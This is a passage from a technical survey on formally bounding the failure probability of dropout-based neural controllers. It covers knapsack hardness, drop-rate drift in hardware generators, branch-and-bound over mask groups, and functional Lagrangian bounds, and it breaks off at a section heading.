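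$$a_i=\frac{0.5\,w_i}{T+1}.$$

The state leaves the safe set when $\sum_i a_i m_i<0.5$, that is, when $\sum_i w_i m_i<T+1$. The weights are whole numbers, so this happens exactly when the kept items weigh at most $T$. Every mask has probability $2^{-n}$, so the number of knapsack solutions is $2^n$ times the failure probability. Any fast exact method for computing the failure probability would therefore count knapsack solutions just as fast.

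Gopalan, Klivans and Meka (2010), in *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs*, describe the knapsack problem as #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves such problems in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty lies in the counting, because finding out whether any mask fails for this controller only requires checking the mask that drops every unit.

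Multiplying the pushes by 20 translates the running example the other way, into items of weight 12, 6, 6 and 5 and a capacity of 9. The solutions are the empty set and each of the three lighter items alone, which correspond to the four unsafe masks in the table.

Many cases are easy even though the problem is hard in general. Jin, Park and Saha (2026), in *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack*, note that dynamic programming solves the problem exactly in time polynomial in $n$ and $T$. This is slow only if $T$ is enormous, as it would be if the weights needed many digits. A verifier can avoid this by rounding in a known direction. Rounding every push down makes the controller look weaker and gives an upper bound on the failure probability, and rounding up gives a lower bound. To one decimal place, the pushes become 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 when rounded down, and 0.6, 0.3,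 0.3 and 0.3 when rounded up. Both lists give 0.0208, so in this case the bounds are equal and the result is exact.

For weights that do not round so conveniently, approximation schemes can guarantee a relative error $\varepsilon$. Gopalan and colleagues start from a diagram with one node for each partial sum. Working backwards from the last item, they merge neighbouring sums if their chances of ending within the capacity differ by at most a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. This leaves on the order of $n/\varepsilon$ nodes per layer, however large the capacity is. Without sampling, the method gives a certified bound that is never below the true value and at most $1+\varepsilon$ times it. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a true failure probability of 0.0208, it would return something between 0.0208 and 0.0211.

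Their method also covers independent coins with any bias, so it applies directly to a keep probability of 0.8. Some other schemes count equally likely subsets, which corresponds to a drop rate of 0.5. Štefankovič, Vempala and Vigoda (2010), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions*, independently found such a scheme, with a running time that grows roughly as $n^3/\varepsilon$. Jin and colleagues have since reduced the best deterministic running time to about $n^{2.4}/\varepsilon^{1.4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

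A real controller may have output weights of both signs, which is easy to handle by treating "dropped" as the knapsack item for each unit whose weight has the wrong sign and adjusting the capacity. Several safety conditions at once, such as limits on both steering and braking, are harder to handle. Gopalan and colleagues can count the masks that satisfy a fixed number $k$ of conditions, but the running time grows as $(n/\varepsilon)^{O(k^2)}$, and the relative error applies to the probability of being safe. If that probability is 0.9792, a 1% error is nearly half the failure probability of 0.0208. It is usually better to bound the probability of violating each condition separately and add the bounds.

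None of these schemes handles a region of states on its own, because each unit's contribution to the action changes with the state. A ReLU layer after the dropout layer adds another difficulty, because the action then depends on many weighted sums, and two masks can share a table entry only if they agree on all of those sums.

### When the drop rate is wrong

The table of masks gives the failure probability for every drop rate at once. Let $N_k$ be the number of unsafe masks that keep exactly $k$ units. If all coins have the same drop rate $d$, the failure probability is

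$$F(d)=\sum_{k=0}^{n}N_k\,(1-d)^k\,d^{\,n-k}.$$

In the running example $N_0=1$, $N_1=3$ and the rest are zero, so

$$F(d)=d^4+3d^3(1-d)=3d^3-2d^4.$$

The formula holds as long as the scaling stays at $1/0.8$, as it does when the random number generator's dropout rate drifts after the engineers have fixed the weights. The formula gives an unsafe probability of 0.0208 at $d=0.2$. At $d=0.25$ it gives 0.0391, nearly twice as much, so the claim that the controller is safe with probability at least 0.9792 would be false.

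Units can also have different drop rates. If only the first unit's drop rate drifts to 0.25, the failure probability is $0.25\times0.104=0.0260$. If only the second unit's does, it is 0.0240. Every unit in this controller pushes the state in the right direction, so a higher drop rate can only increase the failure probability. Checking the upper end of the range guaranteed by the hardware is therefore enough.

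Software generators are rarely a concern here, but specialised chips are. In *MC-CIM*, Shukla and colleagues simulated a circuit that produces mask bits from electrical noise. Small differences between transistors bias the circuit, and some uncalibrated copies almost never produce one of the two values. Across 100 simulated copies with a target of 0.5, the probability of producing a 1 had a standard deviation of 0.35, which their calibrated design reduced to 0.058. An increase of 0.058 in a drop rate of 0.2 would bring it to 0.258, and the four-unit controller would then fail with probability 0.0427.

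Shukla and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo dropout tolerates such errors. They varied the drop rate at random, with a standard deviation as large as 0.22, and the spread of the outputs still tracked the network's errors in locating a drone reasonably well. This is good evidence for using the spread as a warning signal, but it has little bearing on a failure probability that comes only from the four least likely combinations of coins, because those are the most sensitive to the drop rate.

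In physical devices, setting the drop rate requires precise voltage control. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation of Dropout Neuronal Units Based on Stochastic Memristive Devices*, built dropout units, meant only for training, from a component whose current varies randomly from pulse to pulse. As they raised a threshold voltage from 0.5 to 0.68 volts, the probability that a unit is active fell from about 100% to about 0%. On average, a 9-millivolt change in that range shifts the drop rate by five percentage points.

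Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chip‐Level Voltage Controlled Magnetic p‐Bits Array with Variation Compensation*, fabricated an array of magnetic random-bit devices for other kinds of random network. One device could produce probabilities from 0.2% to 97.5%, but another of the same design could produce only 9.5% to 89.9%, so no setting would make it drop a unit 5% of the time. Pulses of 0.56, 0.60 and 0.64 nanoseconds gave probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. On a smooth curve through these points, lengthening the pulse by about 0.01 nanoseconds raises the probability from 20% to 25%.

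Digital generators avoid analogue drift, but they round the drop rate. The design in *When Monte-Carlo Dropout Meets Multi-Exit* (2023) compares a uniform random number with the drop rate to decide each mask bit. If that number had eight bits, the nearest available rate to 0.2 would be 51/256, or 0.1992, which is harmless, but with two bits it would be 0.25.

A generator can also have the right drop rate but the wrong distribution over masks. To save circuitry during training, Yeoh, Morie and Tamukoh (2019), in *An Efficient Hardware-Oriented Dropout Algorithm*, store one mask and rotate it to get the others. A layer of 500 units then has at most 500 masks instead of $2^{500}$, which makes enumeration easy but changes the safety probability. Suppose the four-unit controller used the stored mask 1100. All four rotations (1100, 0110, 0011 and 1001) are safe at $x=1$, whereas dropping each unit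 independently at the same rate of 0.5 would fail a quarter of the time. With 1000 as the stored mask, three of the four rotations fail.

Calibration gives the verifier a range of possible drop rates. For the generator in *Navigating the Unknown* (2024), a design for small robots, the engineers estimate the bias from a fixed number of bits. With 500 bits, the estimate of a drop rate near 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.018, so they could easily mistake a true rate of 0.22, at which the failure probability is 0.0273, for 0.20. If the tests establish only that the coins are independent and that each has a drop rate of at most 0.25, the safety probability to put in the certificate is 0.9609.

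## Bounding the probability by grouping masks

Checking masks one at a time repeats nearly the same proof many times. In the four-unit controller, any mask that keeps the first unit gives a push of at least 0.6, so it is safe at $x=1$ whichever of the other three units it drops. This one proof covers eight masks, which together have 80% of the probability.

A mask group is a set of masks that a verifier handles together. The simplest kind fixes some units as kept or dropped and leaves the others free. If each unit is kept independently with probability $q$, the group's probability is the product of a factor $q$ for each unit fixed as kept and $1-q$ for each unit fixed as dropped. Free units contribute a factor of 1 because the group includes both outcomes.

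### Labelling a group

Interval bound propagation can cover a whole group with one change at the dropout layer. Suppose a unit's output before dropout lies in $[l,u]$. After dropout, the verifier uses

- $[l/q,\;u/q]$ if the group keeps the unit,
- $[0,0]$ if the group drops it,
- $[\min(0,l/q),\;\max(0,u/q)]$ if the unit is free.

The interval for a free unit is the smallest containing 0 and every possible scaled output. For a ReLU unit, $l$ is never negative, so the interval is $[0,u/q]$. The verifier propagates these intervals through the remaining layers and the plant model to get an interval for the next state. The group is safe if that interval lies inside the safe set, unsafe if it lies entirely outside, and undecided otherwise.

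The full procedure is then:

1. Start with one group in which every unit is free, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.
2. Compute the interval for each new group and label it.
3. Add the mass of each safe group to the lower bound, and subtract the mass of each unsafe group from the upper bound.
4. Pick an undecided group and one of its free units, split the group into the masks that keep the unit and the masks that drop it, and return to step 2.

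The verifier can stop as soon as the bounds settle the claim.

To see that the bounds enclose the true probability, let $A$ be the set of masks that are safe at $x$. The current groups $G_1,\dots,G_r$ never overlap and together contain every mask, because each split replaces a group by its two halves. Since the intervals contain every possible next state, a group labelled safe lies inside $A$ and a group labelled unsafe lies outside it. Therefore

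$$\sum_{G_j\ \text{safe}}\Pr(G_j)\;\le\;\Pr(A)\;\le\;1-\sum_{G_j\ \text{unsafe}}\Pr(G_j),$$

and the gap between the two bounds is the mass of the undecided groups.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives the same argument for a fixed network with random inputs. Its proof that the method always finishes also requires the assumption that the output has zero probability of falling exactly on the edge of the acceptable set. This assumption is unnecessary for masks at a fixed state, because a group with no free units contains only one mask. Its interval shrinks to a single number, which is either safe or unsafe, ignoring rounding errors.

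### The four-unit controller at $x=1$

In this table a dot marks a free unit, so 01·· is the group that drops the first unit, keeps the second and leaves the other two free. A group is safe if every push in its range is at least 0.5.

| Group | Range of $S$ | Mass | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ···· | 0 to 1.45 | 1 | undecided |
| 1··· | 0.60 to 1.45 | 0.8 | **safe** |
| 0··· | 0 to 0.85 | 0.2 | undecided |
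| 01·· | 0.30 to 0.85 | 0.16 | undecided |
| 00·· | 0 to 0.55 | 0.04 | undecided |
| 011· | 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.128 | **safe** |
| 010· | 0.30 to 0.55 | 0.032 | undecided |
| 001· | 0.30 to 0.55 | 0.032 | undecided |
| 000· | 0 to 0.25 | 0.008 | **unsafe** |
| 0101 | 0.55 | 0.0256 | **safe** |
| 0100 | 0.30 | 0.0064 | **unsafe** |
| 0011 | 0.55 | 0.0256 | **safe** |
| 0010 | 0.30 | 0.0064 | **unsafe** |

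Splitting on the first unit gives the bounds $[0.8,\,1]$. Splitting on the second doesn't change them, because both resulting groups stay undecided. Splitting on the third tightens them to $[0.928,\,0.992]$, and splitting on the fourth gives the exact value, 0.9792, with seven final groups.

This took thirteen interval computations, which saves little over the sixteen runs needed to check every mask. But the full answer is often unnecessary. To prove "safe with probability at least 0.92", the verifier can stop after seven computations, once it has found that 011· is safe.

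Plain intervals are too wide for the whole region $[0,1]$, as they were for the dropout-off network, and linear bounds again fix this. A free unit's output after dropout lies between 0 and $x/q$, so for the group 1··· the next state lies between $0.05x$ and $0.9x$, which is safe for every $x$ in the region. A group is unsafe for the region if all its masks fail at the same state, and this happens at $x=1$ for each unsafe group in the table. The same seven groups therefore give $P_{\text{all}}=0.9792$.

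### What to split first

The procedure is a form of branch and bound, a general search method that many deterministic verifiers use to divide a box of inputs. Several recent methods apply it to fixed networks with random inputs. On the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues took 21 seconds on average, against 33 minutes for an earlier tool. It accepts whole-number inputs, so in principle a dropout coin can be an extra 0-or-1 input that multiplies its unit's output. The number of inputs is the obstacle, because a dropout layer can easily add hundreds of coins. Boetius and colleagues avoid random weights for a similar reason, since a network typically has far more weights than inputs.

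The method splits the undecided group with the largest probability first, since settling that group would narrow the bounds most. In the table, this means splitting 01·· before 00··.

The order in which the verifier splits the units also matters. If it starts with any unit other than the first, both halves stay undecided and the bounds remain $[0,1]$. Going through the units in reverse order produces eleven final groups instead of seven. One rule that Boetius and colleagues consider is to cut the input with the widest range, but it can't choose between coins because every free coin ranges from 0 to 1. Another is to try each possible cut with interval arithmetic, which takes little compute, and pick the one that gets closest to a verdict. For the margin $S-0.5$, keeping the first unit gives a lower bound of 0.1, which already proves safety. Keeping the second or third gives $-0.2$ and keeping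 the fourth gives $-0.25$, so this rule correctly starts with the first unit.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples to decide how to divide the input space into boxes. They draw random inputs, discard most of those far from the boundary between safe and unsafe, and fit a regression tree, which puts inputs with similar outputs in the same box. A deterministic verifier then checks each box, so the bound is certified even though the boxes were chosen from samples. They report that the method runs up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound.

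This idea carries over well to masks. A tree fitted to the pushes of the four-unit controller would split on the first unit, which accounts for about 60% of the variance of $S$. Li, Chen and colleagues also draw half their samples from the input distribution and half uniformly, partly to better balance safe and unsafe points. Uniform sampling makes a large difference to this balance for masks, since at $x=1$ a quarter of masks drawn uniformly fail, compared with only 2.08% of those drawn from the mask law.

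Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, cut on hidden units instead of inputs. Each cut separates the cases where the sum entering a ReLU is negative from those where it is not. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter. Their method outperformed earlier ones on networks with a medium or large number of inputs, which seems to suit dropout. But the probabilities become hard to compute, because the condition that a second-layer unit receives a positive sum is a linear inequality in the coins, and finding its exact probability is the knapsack counting problem from the previous section. For non-Gaussian inputs, Wang and Tsiotras suggest integration or Monte Carlo sampling, but sampling would turn the certified bound into a statistical one.

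A verifier can still get some of the benefit by defining the groups by coins alone, which keeps each group's probability mass a simple product. It can then split on the signs of ReLU inputs when it tries to prove a single group safe, because that proof involves no probabilities.

### Grouping by the number of dropped units

Another way to form groups is to put together all masks that keep exactly $k$ of the $n$ units. If the units share a keep probability, the group has mass

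$$\binom nk q^k(1-q)^{n-k}.$$

For one dropout layer followed by a linear output, the range of pushes comes from sorting. The smallest push is the sum of the $k$ smallest contributions, and the largest is the sum of the $k$ largest. The four-unit controller has five such groups:

| Units dropped | Range of $S$ | Mass | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | 0.4096 | **safe** |
| 1 | 0.85 to 1.20 | 0.4096 | **safe** |
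| 2 | 0.55 to 0.90 | 0.1536 | **safe** |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.60 | 0.0256 | undecided |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0016 | **unsafe** |

The bounds are $[0.9728,\,0.9984]$, tighter than those from splitting on three units. Combining the two methods also helps. Of the masks that drop three units, the one that keeps the first unit is safe and has mass 0.0064. The other three have pushes between 0.25 and 0.30, so they are unsafe, with a total mass of 0.0192. There are now six groups, and the probability is exactly 0.9792.

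The advantage is much greater in a wide layer. Suppose 256 units share the total push of 1.45 equally, with the same keep probability of 0.8. The controller is then safe at $x=1$ if at least 89 units survive. The most likely mask keeps all 256 units and has probability $0.8^{256}$, or about $1.5\times10^{-25}$. Proving a trillion masks safe one by one would therefore certify a total probability below $10^{-12}$.

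Fixing units one at a time is better but still impractical here. A safe group would have to fix at least 89 units as kept, so its probability could be at most $0.8^{89}$, about $2.4\times10^{-9}$. Reaching a total probability of 0.99 would take more than 400 million groups. Grouping by the number of dropped units takes only 257. Because all the pushes are equal, each of these groups has a single possible value of $S$, so the failure probability can be calculated exactly, and it is below $10^{-54}$.

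In the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), Joachim Sicking estimates that the repeated passes of Monte Carlo dropout increase computation by a factor of 20 to 100. He notes that practitioners therefore often use dropout only in the last layer.

### Several dropout layers

With several layers, a group needs one count of dropped units per layer. Three layers of 256 units have about 17 million combinations of counts. In each layer, the number of dropped units is between 32 and 70 more than 99% of the time, so 59,319 combinations contain nearly all the probability. A computer can handle that many, but the bounds become loose.

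One cause is that interval bounds treat units as independent. Suppose two units each output 1 and exactly one survives, sending on 1.25 while the other sends on 0. In the next layer, unit A receives only the first output and unit B only the second, so their sum is always 1.25. Interval bounds give $[0,1.25]$ for each of A and B, and hence $[0,2.5]$ for the sum, as if both of the original units could survive. Fixing whether the first of them survives would remove the error, but splitting by count cannot, because the number of survivors is already fixed at one.

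Another cause is that a count group includes some very unusual masks. Suppose a second-layer unit receives an output of 1 from each of 256 units, half of them with weight $+1$ and half with weight $-1$. If 51 units drop out, the scaled sum can be anywhere from $-63.75$ to $63.75$, reaching an extreme only if all 51 come from the same half. For a random mask with this count, the standard deviation of the sum is about 8, so the extremes almost never occur. But the group is safe only if every mask in it is safe, so a few rare masks can leave a large probability mass undecided.

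Mixed-integer programming, which optimises over whole-number and continuous variables together, can deal with the lost dependence. If a unit's output $h$ lies between 0 and $u$, and $\tilde h$ is its value after dropout, the constraints

$$0\le\tilde h\le\frac uq\,m,\qquad \frac hq-\frac uq(1-m)\le\tilde h\le\frac hq$$

force $\tilde h=0$ when $m=0$ and $\tilde h=h/q$ when $m=1$. Every later unit refers to the same coin $m$, so the solver never treats a unit as kept in one place and dropped in another. It can also include the requirement that exactly $k$ coins equal 1. The price is a running time that can grow exponentially, and the freak masks remain a problem, because a solver that finds one correctly reports that the group is not safe. A verifier can then split the group further or sample masks inside it (covered in a later section). Berrada and colleagues avoid groups altogether by bounding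 an average over all masks.

### Boxes of weights in Bayesian networks

Wicker and colleagues add up probabilities in a similar way for networks with Gaussian weights. Their algorithm draws a set of weights at random and widens each weight into an interval, giving a box of networks around the sampled one. It then propagates the input region and the weight box through the network together. It keeps the box if all the resulting outputs are acceptable, and otherwise discards it and draws again. The probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities.

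Adding these probabilities is valid only if the boxes are disjoint, so the algorithm merges boxes that overlap. Merging needs care because the smallest box around two overlapping boxes usually contains weights that lie in neither. Mask groups produced by splitting cannot overlap, and they give both a lower and an upper bound. Wicker and colleagues obtain only a lower bound because they count only safe boxes.

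One test of the method used an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden units. For the property that the network always advises descending in certain encounters, interval bounds certified a probability of 0.9739 in 136 seconds, and linear bounds certified 0.9798 in 723 seconds. For a handwritten-digit network with two hidden layers of 512 units, the average certified bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. That is impressive for a network with almost a million weights, but the test allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.001.

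Wicker and colleagues say that the method extends to dropout if Monte Carlo sampling replaces the Gaussian formula for the probabilities, but their boxes would not work well there. In a dropout network, each weight leaving a droppable unit is either 0 or its scaled value, so a narrow box around one sampled network contains exactly one mask. In the 256-unit layer, that mask has a probability of at most $1.5\times10^{-25}$. To include more masks, the box has to span the range from 0 to the scaled value for the weights leaving some units. The box is then a mask group, and if units are dropped independently, its probability is a product of the units' probabilities and can be computed without sampling.

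*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) searches for larger safe boxes by expanding them step by step, guided by the network's gradient. This gave bounds up to 40% tighter than the best earlier ones. The paper also notes that mixed-integer programming does not apply directly to Bayesian networks, because random weights in successive layers multiply one another. Dropout avoids this obstacle because one factor in each product is 0 or 1, which lets the constraints above make the product linear. *BNN-DP* (2023) instead rewrites the robustness of a Bayesian network as a dynamic program and relaxes it to compute bounds efficiently.

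### When most subnetworks behave alike

Groups work best when masks with the same number of dropped units produce similar actions. Research on hardware failures helps explain when this happens, because a failed neuron outputs zero, like a dropped unit. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) gives the example of a satellite chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50 to radiation. Testing every possible set of 50 failed neurons would mean testing about $2\times10^{40}$ networks.

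Instead, they start from a worst-case bound that uses only the sizes of the weights and layers. If $f_\ell$ of the $N_\ell$ neurons in layer $\ell$ fail, the output of a network with $L$ hidden layers changes by at most

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} C_\ell f_\ell\,K^{L-\ell}\,W_{L+1}\prod_{j=\ell+1}^{L}(N_j-f_j)\,W_j .$$

Here $C_\ell$ is the largest output of any neuron in layer $\ell$, $W_j$ is the largest absolute weight entering layer $j$ (with $W_{L+1}$ for the output), and $K$ is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for a ReLU. Each failure in layer $\ell$ removes at most $C_\ell$, and each later layer can multiply the error by $K W_j$ times its number of surviving neurons. In a ReLU network with 256 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.1, this factor can reach 25.6 per layer, so the bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful as networks get deeper.

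For the four-unit controller at $x=1$, the bound is $0.6f$. Compared with the mask that keeps every unit, the push can fall by 0.95 before the controller fails. The formula therefore proves that every mask with at most one dropped unit is safe, and these masks have a total probability of 0.8192. Sorting gave 0.9728 because it does not assume that every dropped unit has the largest weight. In the 256-unit layer, all the weights are equal, so the formula gives the exact limit of 167 dropped units.

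Experiments by El Mhamdi and colleagues also support the conclusion that networks withstand failures better if their weights are small and evenly distributed. The researchers tried using the average weight instead of the largest one. This is less pessimistic, but only experiments support it, so it does not give a certified bound.

Even weights also make failures rarer through averaging. The push has the same mean, 1.16, in both versions of the controller, but its standard deviation is 0.31 with four units and 0.036 with 256. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded terms, turns this into a certificate without any groups. If $a_i$ is the push of unit $i$, the failure probability at $x=1$ is at most

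$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,(1.16-0.5)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}\right).$$

This is 0.24 for the four-unit controller, more than ten times the true value, and about $10^{-46}$ for the 256-unit one.

*Approximation Property of Dropout Neural Networks* (Yao, 2026) studies how large a network must be for one random mask to be accurate at every input, within an error $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is the same order of quantifiers as in $P_{\text{all}}$. Each connection has its own coin in the paper, but the argument about the output layer applies equally to a last hidden layer with one coin per unit and a single output. Even for the function $(1+x_1)/2$, the number of connections into the output must grow in proportion to $\varepsilon^{-2}\log(1/\delta)$. Halving the error takes four times as many connections, while reducing the failure probability adds relatively few.

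Yao also gives a construction for this function that achieves the same growth. With a keep probability of 0.8 and an error of 0.1, the construction needs 621 hidden units for a failure probability of 1%, and 1,161 for 0.01%. For general functions of $D$ variables with $s$ bounded derivatives, the size grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-\max(D/s,\,2)}$. When the function is smooth enough that $D<2s$, the redundancy needed to withstand dropout determines this growth.

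These results describe how the required size grows, but the constants are far from settled. With a keep probability of 0.8, an error of 1/2048 and a failure probability of 1%, the lower bound is ten connections, while the construction uses 26 million hidden units. The paper is a recent single-author preprint, written with some AI assistance, as its author discloses. It concerns networks with weights chosen to withstand dropout, so a trained controller with 621 units has no such guarantee until a verifier has checked its weights.

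## Bounding an average over all masks with Lagrange multipliers

A verifier that checks masks in groups can leave a large group undecided because of a few rare masks. Berrada and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding an average over all masks, in which each mask counts in proportion to its probability. Their method, the functional Lagrangian, computes the bound layer by layer without listing the masks.

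### One constraint per layer

Let $x_0$ be the network's input, $x_k$ the vector of activations after layer $k$, and $x_K$ the output, which has cost $c(x_K)$. The aim is to find an upper bound on the average cost over dropout masks that holds for every input in a box $\mathcal X_0$.

With dropout on, the same activations $x$ can lead to many different activations $y$ in the next layer. Write $\pi_k(y|x)$ for the probability of each, and $p_k$ for the distribution of $x_k$. Neighbouring layers must then satisfy

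$$p_{k+1}(y)=\int \pi_k(y|x)\,p_k(x)\,dx\qquad\text{for every }y .$$

For a dropout layer the integral includes a sum over masks. Maximising the average cost under these constraints is intractable in general, so Berrada and colleagues relax them with Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique that replaces each constraint with a penalty for violating it. Here each possible $y$ has its own equation, so the multiplier is a function $\lambda_{k+1}(y)$ of the activations instead of a single number.

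Once the constraints are gone, the layers no longer depend on one another, and each can be maximised separately. The worst distribution for a middle layer puts all its probability on one list of activations, so the search is over activations only. The result is the dual bound

$$g(\lambda)=\max_{x_K}\big[c(x_K)-\lambda_K(x_K)\big]+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\max_{x_k}\Big[\mathbb E\big[\lambda_{k+1}(x_{k+1})\,|\,x_k\big]-\lambda_k(x_k)\Big]+\max_{x_0}\mathbb E\big[\lambda_1(x_1)\,|\,x_0\big],$$

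where each maximum runs over a box that is certain to contain that layer's activations.

This bound is valid for every choice of the functions $\lambda_k$, and the reason is elementary. For any input,

$$\mathbb E[c(x_K)]=\mathbb E\big[c(x_K)-\lambda_K(x_K)\big]+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\mathbb E\big[\lambda_{k+1}(x_{k+1})-\lambda_k(x_k)\big]+\mathbb E[\lambda_1(x_1)],$$

because every $\lambda$ term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. An average is never larger than a maximum, and replacing each average on the right by the corresponding maximum gives $g(\lambda)$. A poor choice of multipliers therefore makes the bound loose but never wrong.

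The bound is exact if $\lambda_K=c$ and each earlier $\lambda_k(x)$ is the average of $\lambda_{k+1}$ over the next layer's activations, given $x$. Every bracket is then zero except the last term, which equals the largest average cost. Computing these ideal multipliers is as hard as the original problem, so in practice a program restricts them to a simple family of functions and improves the parameters by gradient descent. It can solve the separate maximisations approximately during the descent, as long as the final evaluation is exact or an overestimate.

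### Their small example, corrected

Berrada and colleagues illustrate the method with two random numbers. The first, $X_0$, lies between $-1$ and 1 and has mean 0 and variance 1, so it must be $-1$ or 1 with equal probability. Given $X_0$, the second, $X_1$, follows a normal distribution centred at $X_0^2=1$ with variance 1, truncated to $[0,1]$. The task is to find an upper bound on the average of $e^{-X_1}$.

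Ignoring the probabilities and taking the worst case, $X_1=0$, gives a bound of 1. With a linear multiplier $\lambda(x)=\theta x$, the bound becomes

$$\max_{0\le x\le1}\big(e^{-x}-\theta x\big)+\theta\,\mathbb E[X_1].$$

The paper sets $\mathbb E[X_1]$ equal to $X_0^2$, which is 1. The choice $\theta=e^{-1}-1\approx-0.632$ then makes the maximum 1 and the whole expression $1-0.632\approx0.37$.

That last step is wrong because truncating the normal distribution changes its mean, and here the truncation removes everything above the centre. The mean of $X_1$ is 0.540, so the same $\theta$ gives $1-0.632\times0.540\approx0.659$. The exact average is $e^{-1/2}\approx0.607$, so 0.37 cannot be an upper bound. The theorem is unaffected, and the corrected bound is still much better than 1. The ideal multiplier $\lambda(x)=e^{-x}$ gives the exact average.

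### Why linear multipliers suit dropout

Suppose a layer computes $x_{k+1}=Wh+b$, where dropout makes the weights $W$ random. For a linear multiplier $\lambda_{k+1}(y)=\theta^\top y$,

$$\mathbb E\big[\theta^\top(Wh+b)\big]=\theta^\top\big(\mathbb E[W]\,h+b\big),$$

so only the mean of the mask enters. With the usual scaling, $m_i/q$ equals 1 on average, and $\mathbb E[W]$ is simply the weight matrix of the dropout-off network. A layer with 128 droppable units has about $3\times10^{38}$ masks, yet this step takes no more work than it would without dropout. The maximisation over a ReLU layer is also easy, because it splits into one problem per unit. Each is piecewise linear, so its largest value is at the lower limit, the upper limit or zero.

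The bound still depends on more than the dropout-off network, because the boxes must contain the activations under every mask. With linear multipliers, only the boxes account for how far individual masks stray from the mean. The same bound therefore holds for any mask distribution with the same mean and the same boxes, even if several units share one random draw. It remains valid if the draws within a layer are wrongly assumed to be independent, but it cannot become tighter when they are independent.

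For a classifier, the last maximisation involves the softmax. Berrada and colleagues solve it exactly by trying every combination in which each score is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or strictly between them. Ten classes give $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations, regardless of the size of the rest of the network.

### Results on unfamiliar images

Their main test of dropout networks was detecting images unlike the training data. The detector averages the softmax probabilities over all masks and flags an image as unfamiliar if the largest average is below a threshold. An attacker may change each pixel of an unfamiliar image by up to $\varepsilon$ to make the network more confident.

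The area under the curve (AUC) measures such a detector without fixing the threshold. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar images caught against the share of familiar images wrongly flagged. Its area equals the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The guaranteed AUC uses a proven upper bound on the confidence in each unfamiliar image. The attack-based AUC uses the highest confidence an attack achieved, so the worst-case AUC lies between the two.

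One dropout network was LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and tested on unfamiliar data from EMNIST, a related collection. The others were three VGG-style networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100. The times are medians per image, with the seconds needed to compute the boxes listed first and the seconds added by the multipliers second.

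| Dropout network | $\varepsilon$ | Guaranteed AUC, boxes alone | Guaranteed AUC, with multipliers | Attack-based AUC | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.01 | 0% | 29.8% | 71.6% | 53.2 + 52.4 |
| LeNet | 0.03 | 0% | 14.1% | 57.6% | 52.4 + 51.1 |
| LeNet | 0.05 | 0% | 3.1% | 44.0% | 55.4 + 54.1 |
| VGG-16 | 0.001 | 0% | 25.6% | 60.9% | 50.8 + 35.0 |
| VGG-32 | 0.001 | 0% | 25.8% | 64.7% | 82.3 + 40.9 |
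| VGG-64 | 0.001 | 0% | 29.5% | 67.4% | 371.7 + 48.7 |

Some guarantee is an improvement on none, and the networks were not specially trained to make verification easier. But every guaranteed value is below 50%. A detector that assigned scores at random would have an AUC of 50% under any attack, so none of these certificates proves that the dropout detector beats guessing, and for LeNet at 0.05 the attack shows that it doesn't.

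The same experiments included a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of 128 units, whose weights followed Gaussian distributions cut off at three standard deviations. This network has no dropout masks, so its results should be considered separately from the dropout results. The multipliers raised its guaranteed AUC from 55.4% to 65.0% at $\varepsilon=0.01$, from 38.5% to 53.1% at $\varepsilon=0.03$, and from 18.9% to 36.1% at $\varepsilon=0.05$. The attack-based AUC values were between 86.9% and 88.8%.

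These results date from 2021 and concern image classifiers with dropout in a single layer near the output, at a drop rate of 0.5 in LeNet and 0.2 in the VGG networks. A controller with dropout in several layers would be harder to verify, because each random layer widens the boxes for the layers after it. When the researchers repeated the test with plain interval bounds at the random layer, the guaranteed values for the dropout networks fell by only 0.8 to 3.9 percentage points. They had expected plain intervals to do well with only one random layer.

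The closest successor, *BNN-DP*, works backwards from the output with the same recursion that defines the ideal multipliers, but replaces each function with simpler upper and lower bounds. On fully connected networks with Gaussian weights and real-valued outputs, its bounds were one to four orders of magnitude tighter than those of the functional Lagrangian. On small networks with dropout in their convolutional layers, however, the functional Lagrangian certified perturbations 1.3 to 1.8 times as large, but took an average of 546 seconds instead of 3.7 on one dataset and 251 instead of 1.8 on the other. The comparison is not quite fair, since the functional Lagrangian ignored Gaussian weights more than five standard deviations from their mean. *BNN-DP* also treats a dropout prediction as the average of a finite set of networks, which equals the average over all masks only if the set includes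 a network for every mask.

### From an average to a failure probability

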